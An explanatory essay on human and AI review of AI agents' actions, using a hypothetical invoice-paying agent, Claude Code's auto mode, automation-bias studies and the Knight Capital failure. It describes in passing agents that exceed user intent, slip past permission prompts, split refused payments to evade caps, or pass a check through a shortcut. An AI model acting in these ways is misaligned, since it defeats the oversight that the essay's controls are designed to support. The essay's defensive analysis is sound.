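European payment rules provide a model for the binding. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, when someone pays online, the authentication code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. A gateway can do the same by computing a digital fingerprint of the whole order, which changes if any digit in the order changes. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents in web browsers. Software records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and stops the action if they differ. Checking only before the click isn't enough, because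 the web page can change between the click and the sending of the request.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of the software environments in which agents run. They could check eight for whether an action could change after approval, and in four it could. They could check seven for a limit on the number of approval requests within a run, and none had one. A company would need to add this limit itself, since a reviewer facing hundreds of requests is likely to stop reading them.

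Refusing a request because no reviewer answered in time can leave a supplier waiting for money. The gateway can reduce that harm by passing the request to a second reviewer before the deadline.

The log should help the company measure how well review works as well as assign blame. Lonkar would count four outcomes separately: machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors she accepted, correct outputs she changed unnecessarily, and unclear cases she passed on. The company needs the first two to estimate its catch rate. It will learn of some accepted errors only when a supplier complains, so the estimate will come late and probably be too high.

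Before resuming, the gateway should also check that the payment still makes sense. If the approval took three hours, a clerk may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime.

### Why approving a plan misses errors in its details

Approving a whole plan at once can save the reviewer time, but it can hide errors in individual actions. Suppose the agent proposes to "pay all approved invoices due this week, oldest first." The reviewer can judge whether the company has enough cash and whether the order is fair to suppliers. But the plan contains no account numbers, so she can't catch a wrong one, and the agent may not have read that invoice yet.

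A plan can also go out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that windows change while an agent works, that permission prompts can appear after it has formed its plan, and that it may see a tool's state only after using the tool. A reviewer who approved the plan hasn't approved whatever the agent later does to get past an unexpected prompt.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work by asking twelve employees of a large technology firm to use Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. The participants could edit the agent's plan in advance, had to approve irreversible actions, and could read a record of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong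 answer, despite these opportunities to intervene.

In a further study with twelve participants, the researchers compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and whether the agent had met them. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. These are small studies of question-answering and browsing tasks, but the explanation also fits the invoice agent. It matches an invoice to an order, checks the supplier and pays, which is a reasonable process, but the account number can still be wrong.

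People look harder at plans than at single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This makes plan approval useful for correcting an agent's direction. The figures don't show that people find more errors in plans, since a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else, and most single actions are probably harmless.

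A company can get some of the convenience of plan approval without the vagueness by approving a list of exact actions. Kodathala and colleagues require that when one approval covers several actions, every detail must match what the person approved, except those she explicitly left open within a limit. The approval must also expire after a set time and number of uses. The reviewer could approve 40 named invoices, each with its account number and maximum amount, until Friday. She would still have to check 40 account numbers, but software could first pick out the three that had changed since the last payment.

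### The Singapore Consensus and earned autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, including human oversight.

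The principle assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods it covers are approval beforehand, live monitoring, review in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. Developers should build a way for an agent to pause and ask, and the organisations that use the agent should decide which methods fit their situation. If one agent passes work to another, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent along the chain.

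The principle also allows a company to relax its approval requirements if an agent proves reliable. Developers should base such decisions on performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy permanently. Under the break-even rule, if the invoice agent's error rate fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000, the threshold for approval would rise from $833 to about $3,300, and the reviewers could spend their time on larger payments.

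The main objection is that the company can learn little about rare cases from a good record on routine ones. Even for routine payments, a clean record can be luck. An agent that gets one payment in 500 wrong will still get through 1,000 without an error about one time in seven. Lonkar formally proves that zero observed errors never justify an estimate of zero risk. After 1,000 payments without an error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 330.

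The uncertainty is much larger for rare cases. Suppose five of the day's 1,000 payments go to recently changed accounts, and the agent gets all five right. An agent that failed on 45% of such payments would still have a 5% chance of getting five in a row right. So 1,000 correct payments are only weak evidence that the agent is reliable on the kind of payment that most needs checking.

Human review can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. If the company counts only the errors that its reviewer catches, it will record 1.2 wrong payments a day instead of two, and a more careless reviewer would make the count even lower. IMDA, the authority responsible for Singapore's framework for AI agents, recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. Such an audit would need to include payments that the reviewer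 approved, in order to find the errors the reviewer missed.

Despite this objection, an agent can still earn autonomy if the company keeps a separate record for each kind of action. Lonkar suggests acceptance tests in which a strong average can't make up for failures in critical details such as amounts and identifiers. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's 10,000 correct payments to regular suppliers could justify less approval for regular suppliers, but not for changed accounts. To learn sooner how the agent handles changed accounts, the company could create test invoices, although an agent that handles these well may still fail on real ones. Replacing the model inside the agent also restarts the record, at least in part.

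### Letting another AI model review the actions

A second AI model can review every action for far less than $1 and doesn't get tired. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which another model, instead of the user, reviews the riskier actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse. All other actions go to a reviewing model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it reviews that action again with more careful reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the exact commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make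 a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

The strongest evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding a human reviewer like them would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

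Three things weaken the comparison. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product, the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often subtle. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic found that the reviewing model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

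If these rates carried over to invoices, which nobody has shown, a person would have six payments a day to check instead of 1,000, which would take about twelve minutes. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, so it would block four correct payments a day, along with about 1.7 of the two wrong ones. About one wrong payment would get through every three days, whereas a person who reviewed all 1,000 at a 60% catch rate would miss roughly four every five days.

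An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Zhu and Cai argue that a critic which sees the same misleading context as the agent is not an external check, and that models with shared training data and sources tend to make the same errors. If the agent and the reviewer read the account number from the same corrupted list, both will find it correct. Anthropic's design wouldn't solve this problem for invoices, because its reviewing model doesn't see the documents the agent has read and so couldn't detect that $2,000 had become $20,000. An invoice reviewer needs the original invoice and an account number from a source that the agent cannot change.

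The company could therefore let an AI model check every payment and still require a person's approval for large payments and changed accounts. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

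## Make sure the reviewer can catch errors

An approval step prevents losses only if the reviewer notices the errors. The break-even rule is based on her catching 60% of wrong payments. In experiments on comparable work, people have caught as few as 5% of a machine's errors and as many as two thirds. Much of the difference comes from their working conditions, such as how rare the errors are and how many requests they have already answered.

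### Why people miss rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate industrial processes because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over if it fails. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses skill, and when she does have to take over, the situation is likely to be difficult because the automation has just failed. Bainbridge also cited earlier research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

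Her paper argues from industrial experience, but later experiments support parts of it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that required responding to gauge readings. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid was usually right and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

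This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The 97% shows the task was easy. Students with the aid checked the gauges less carefully. An invoice reviewer may likewise stop comparing account numbers if the agent usually flags the suspicious ones.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The invoice agent's errors are rarer still, at one in 500. Comparing two account numbers isn't much like searching a cluttered picture, so the 30% figure doesn't apply directly, but rarity probably makes the invoice reviewer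 miss more errors too.

All of these problems were present in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on a safety operator to intervene, but the operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

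They also listed ways Uber had made that failure more likely. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. It also had no adequate way of dealing with complacency in an operator whose job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

### Approval fatigue

People who oversee AI agents face constant approval requests, unlike the Uber operator, who sat through long stretches when nothing happened. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

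In the largest measurement, an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. A reviewer can reach 50 requests quickly. At two minutes per payment, an invoice reviewer gets there in an hour and 40 minutes.

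Many programmers turn off permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. A company that counts its approval steps would record a safeguard in all these cases, even though some of its staff may have disabled it.

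It is harder to tell from usage data whether people who approve fewer actions are also watching less. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same users as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

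Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The fall may be harmless, because a better agent needs fewer corrections, but inattentive staff would also intervene less. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many errors there were to catch.

### More information does not always help

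A better display might help the reviewer catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one after their first two studies and tested it with twelve new participants, who judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The display listed each task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, stated the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence. Participants aimed to spend at most five minutes on each answer and could use a browser to check it.

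Participants judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the old screen and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers. Participants did find errors faster with the new screen, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because of the reassuring green check marks.

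The study is small, but its conditions favored the participants, since half the answers were wrong and their only task was to look for errors. There is no obvious reason to expect a reviewer to do better than the participants' 54% when only one payment in 500 is wrong and it arrives at the end of a long day.

Fieldwork in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows the kind of error that can get through. A computational biology laboratory was testing AI agents on routine analyses, including a comparison of how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only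 when they went back through the agent's steps.

But going through the steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a method that took less work. To check an analysis of how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The plot works because it targets a particular kind of error, but it misses others. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

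An invoice reviewer could have a similar cue, such as a graph of each supplier's payments this week against its usual total. The reviewer would spot a bill paid twice much faster with the graph than with a log of the agent's reasoning, but the graph wouldn't help them spot a wrong account number. Passi and Singh studied one laboratory and did not measure how many errors its scientists missed, so their work is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how often reviewers catch them.

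### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because the machine did the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who use AI agents, and sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An employee who delegates her work to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and recognizing mistakes. She needs these skills to judge the agent's work, and a beginner may never acquire them.

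Developers often train and evaluate their systems on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and hide awkward details, which makes careful review even harder.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Anthropic's testers provide some direct support for the decline within a single session, while the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's own reports and on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Some of the closest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors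 found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she must keep in her head. This difference makes adapting harder, but people may still manage it. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, and the identical catch rates with the two screens support that doubt.

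### Green's case against oversight requirements

If people are poor supervisors, laws that require human supervision may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can supervise the algorithms, which the evidence contradicts. Because everyone shares this assumption, the policies also legitimise algorithms that people could not otherwise defend.

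Suppose a benefits office wants to use an unreliable fraud score. Critics object, and the office answers that a caseworker will review every case. This answer weakens the objection even if the caseworker has four minutes per case and almost never disagrees with the score. When a family wrongly loses its income because of the score, the office can blame the caseworker who signed off. The review shields the software's seller and the managers who bought it from blame without protecting anyone else.

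Green wrote about government algorithms before AI agents were in common use, but policymakers still propose the same remedy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and new state bills.

The first flaw is easy to overstate, because the invoice company's reviewer still prevents half the losses if she catches half the errors. The second is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any reviewer whose catch rate nobody has measured. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. A private company has no such public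 review, but it could still adopt the rule that nobody may count human review as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

### Conditions for effective oversight, and remedies

Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that the person overseeing a system must meet. The table applies them to the invoice reviewer.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How the company could undermine it | Remedy |
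|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her refusal stops the payment | The agent can submit the same payment again to another reviewer | The gateway blocks repeats of a refused payment |
| Epistemic access | She can find out whether the payment is wrong | The screen shows only names and amounts | Show the account number from a separate record |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her judgement | She reviews 240 payments a day without a break | Fewer reviews, regular breaks and a change of task |
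| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch errors | She earns a bonus for clearing the queue | Reward errors found, and drop the speed target |

Passi and Singh give a similar list: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They complain that builders concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button is little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to press it. Sterz and colleagues' list usefully includes the reviewer's motives as well, since a well-informed reviewer with a bonus for speed will still approve payments without checking them properly.

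A follow-up experiment by Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), found that crews of two missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, and followed just as much bad advice, as people working alone. Training about automation bias helped people reject bad advice, but they still missed unannounced events. The invoice company should therefore not expect a second signature to halve its errors, particularly if the second reviewer can see the first one's approval.

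Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures because they don't think any single one is enough. One is to have a second person review consequential actions. Another is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's answer. For instance, the gateway could ask her to type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the separate record before displaying the agent's version. She can't do that without looking at the record. It also takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. The company should use it for changed accounts and large payments, where the check is worth ten extra seconds.

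To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying job without the agent. A reviewer might process invoices by hand one morning a week. This addresses Bainbridge's worry, but it reduces the labour the agent saves. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough for people who oversee AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues present their remedies as proposals drawn from other fields, not as tested methods.

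### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The company can't estimate the catch rate well from ordinary work. When one payment in 500 is wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the reviewer misses one error per 1,250 payments, so an auditor would have to recheck about 25,000 payments to find 20 missed errors. Planting errors is much quicker. Airport security services have long done this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for AI agents.

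Suppose the reviewers see the 300 larger payments each day. The test could run as follows.

1. The company prepares 100 payment requests that look like real ones, each with one known error.
2. The gateway marks them invisibly, so that no money leaves even if a reviewer approves them.
3. It mixes five a day into the queue at random times, which takes 20 working days and costs about $5 a day in reviewing time.
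4. It counts an error as caught if the reviewer refuses the payment or corrects the fault.
5. It tells the reviewer the result soon after each one.
6. The company separately counts the correct payments that reviewers refuse, since someone who refuses everything would score 100%.

If the reviewers catch 60 of the 100, the best estimate is 60%, but chance could have raised or lowered the result. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about ten percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The break-even payment is therefore between about $714 and $1,000, rather than exactly $833.

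An overall rate can conceal a complete blind spot, as in this invented result:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Amount ten times too high | 25 | 23 |
| Invoice already paid | 25 | 20 |
| Goods never ordered | 25 | 17 |
| Wrong account number | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

These reviewers have the 60% catch rate the company assumed, yet they would let through every payment from a corrupted list of bank accounts. They caught none of the 25 wrong account numbers, so the company can be 95% confident that their catch rate for such errors is below about 11%. The company needs a different screen for those payments, or software that compares the numbers.

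The company should repeat the test, because the catch rate can fall. If it drops to 20%, the break-even payment rises from $833 to $2,500, and the average $2,000 invoice is no longer worth reviewing. At the 5% that Anthropic's testers reached late in a session, the break-even payment would be $10,000. The repeat test can use 20 planted errors instead of 100 and still detect a fall to 20%. Reviewers who still caught 60% of errors would catch seven or fewer of the 20 only about one time in 50, whereas reviewers who caught 20% would nearly always do so.

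The company would do better to find out why the reviewers have stopped noticing errors, and to raise the threshold to $2,500 only if it can't restore the old catch rate. Reviewing the 300 larger payments costs $300 a day. At the current 20% catch rate, it still prevents about $720 of losses a day, compared with about $2,150 at the old rate of 60%.

Planted errors may also improve the reviewing, because five a day raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from one in 500 to about one in 55. In a later series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to reduce misses failed, but short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare. Any improvement from planted errors may still fade after the tests stop, so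 a rate measured during a month of testing may not hold. The company should therefore keep planting a few errors permanently.

The company can plant only errors it has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the test is also a form of workplace surveillance. If the results decide people's pay, they soon stop being a reliable measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff should know that the company plants errors, though not when.

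### Who carries the blame when the reviewer had no real control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system may take the blame for its failures, which protects the organisations that built and deployed it. Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents, whose users can remain formally accountable for results when they no longer know how the agent produced them.

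Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) also make an overseer morally responsible, which gives us a way to judge such cases. Suppose the invoice reviewer approves a $20,000 payment to a stranger's account. She had the power to refuse, but if her screen showed only a familiar name and a normal amount, she could not have known that she should. The company chose that screen, so it is mainly responsible, even if the log shows that she clicked "approve". If the screen displayed a warning in red and she was reading the news, she bears a good part of the responsibility.

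The Uber case lies between these two. The operator had working brakes and a clear duty to watch the road, so she was not powerless, but she was looking at her phone. Uber, however, had put one person in a situation where, based on decades of research, attention could be expected to fail, and it had not checked whether she was paying attention. The NTSB recognised both failures in its findings. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

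Excusing reviewers from all responsibility would be a mistake too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer such errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can make reviewers more attentive, but they still need information that the screen may leave out.

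The company can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or contest its output, and that they give those people time and training as part of the job. The document that specifies these roles can also assign responsibility for each condition of the review to whoever controls it. The manager who sets the number of reviews per day would then be responsible for the fatigue it causes, the team that designs the approval screen for what it leaves out, and the reviewer for errors she had the time, information and authority to stop.

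## Set automatic limits for what happens too fast for people

A reviewer who recognises every error can still be too slow to prevent the damage. What a fault costs before someone stops it depends on how fast it does harm and how long people take to respond:

exposure = loss per minute × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose the invoice agent can send payments without approval, and a malfunction makes it send 100 wrong payments a minute at $2,000 each. The company loses $200,000 a minute. If the person watching takes four minutes to notice, five to decide that the fault is real and one to halt the agent, the company loses $2 million, as much as it normally pays out in a day. If she reacted twice as fast, it would still lose $1 million.

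Now suppose the gateway between the agent and the bank sends no more than $50,000 an hour. The agent reaches that cap after 25 payments, or 15 seconds, and the loss in that hour can't exceed $50,000, whatever the reviewer does. The agent normally pays out $250,000 an hour, so a cap this low can apply only to payments made without a person's approval. If reviewers approve the 300 larger invoices each day, the other 700 come to about $26,000 an hour, which is under the cap.

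A slow fault can cost more than a fast one. A corrupted list of bank accounts misdirects only about $4,200 a minute, but if no supplier complains for two working days, $4 million goes to the wrong accounts. Noticing the fault a day earlier would save $2 million, while a faster stop button would save almost nothing.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, describes how the firm lost over $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

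Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused Power Peg's setting to switch the new code on.

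| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks his work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server runs the old code, which keeps sending orders for customers whose orders are already complete. Senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
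| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the router goes on trading. They remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router has made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, although the true pace was uneven and depended on the prices at which it later got rid of the shares. Its staff noticed the growing positions almost at once, so they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and stopping it. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. But Knight had no clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The best time to act was before 9:30, when the e-mails were already arriving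 but the fault had not yet caused any losses.

Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. They reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they passed the limit in about a second. But nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's monitoring screen also did not show the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of the exact same problem.

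### What the trading rules require

The SEC had adopted a rule against such failures in 2010. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must generally keep these systems under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

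A broker can rely on a person's checks only when people handle the whole order by hand. If any electronic system helps execute the trade, the broker needs automated controls, as SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the firm had concluded that it was in compliance. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

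The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm, before it deploys a trading algorithm, to limit the number and value of the algorithm's orders, the positions it may build up and the number of markets it may use. While the algorithm runs, the firm must block orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range. After a preset number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm's monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds.

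The firm also needs "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must therefore know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Kill functionality would not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. National regulators have supervised these duties differently, and in February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator issued non-binding guidance to make supervision more consistent (ESMA, 2026).

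Exchanges also halt trading automatically. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for US investors, the halts across the whole market depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls in a day. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and does not move back within 15 seconds. The broker TD Ameritrade (2020) reports that market-wide halts happened only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then on four days in March 2020.

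These halts respond to price changes, regardless of who causes them. They can interrupt a panic involving thousands of firms, but they could easily miss a fault like Knight's, because buying some stocks while selling others might barely move the index.

### Six kinds of limit and how they fail

**Narrow permissions** remove some actions altogether. The invoice agent does not need standing orders, so its bank login should not allow them. It does need permission to pay suppliers, which also lets it make wrong payments. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure in a running agent may come from permissions that someone set too broadly when deploying it. If the company blames the model's reasoning instead, it overlooks the permissions it needs to fix.

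**Spending and rate caps** limit the damage even if nobody understands the fault. The company needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, because an agent might split a refused $5,000 payment into ten of $500 to get its job done. If a $50,000 hourly cap resets on the hour, the agent can send $50,000 at 9:59 and the same again at 10:00, so the gateway should count the last 60 minutes instead. If payments resume automatically each hour and nobody looks, the company can still lose $400,000 in a day. It is safer to keep payments blocked until a named person allows them again, as the EU requires for repeated trades.

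A cap limits only what it measures. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a later version of Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, which used improved models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A spending cap would not have counted giving away the console as a loss.

**Cut-outs** halt the agent when its behaviour looks unusual. One that trips at ten payments a minute would stop the runaway agent after six seconds and $20,000. Comparing a system's inputs with its outputs often reveals more. Knight had no adequate control of this kind on its router, which sent millions of orders in response to 212. The invoice company could compare payments with invoices, which would reveal duplicates even at normal speed, but not a wrong account number, because that payment does have an invoice. A cut-out can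 also trip when nothing is wrong, such as on a busy day at the end of the month.

**Timers** halt the agent unless a person renews its permission to run. Requiring renewal every hour prevents the agent from paying invoices all weekend while the office is empty. But an hour is far too long for a fast fault. One that costs $200,000 a minute would cost $12 million in that time. The clerk may also renew permission out of habit, as tired reviewers approve requests, or write a script that renews it for her.

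**Isolation** keeps a fault from spreading. The company could give the agent its own bank account and add money each morning, so that a runaway agent could lose only the balance. Separate accounts also make faults easier to trace. Knight's problem account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Isolation fails if the company reconnects what it separated, for instance by automatically topping up the agent's account when it runs low.

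**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state. The company can restore yesterday's list of bank accounts in minutes if it has kept a copy. But this does not recover money already sent, and it erases any genuine changes made since yesterday. The earlier state can also be worse than the present one. When Knight's technicians rolled back by removing the new code from seven servers, they spread the fault to all eight. The company should test its rollback before it needs it.

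### Setting the threshold

A limit can trip when nothing is wrong or fail to trip during a real problem. The company can estimate how often false alarms would happen by counting the ordinary hours in its records that would have exceeded each possible cap.

The table uses invented results for a year of 2,000 working hours. It assumes that each false alarm costs $200 in checking and delay, and that the agent goes out of control once every two years and loses the full amount of the cap each time.

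| Hourly cap on unapproved payments | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Average yearly loss from runaways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 400 | $80,000 | $15,000 | $95,000 |
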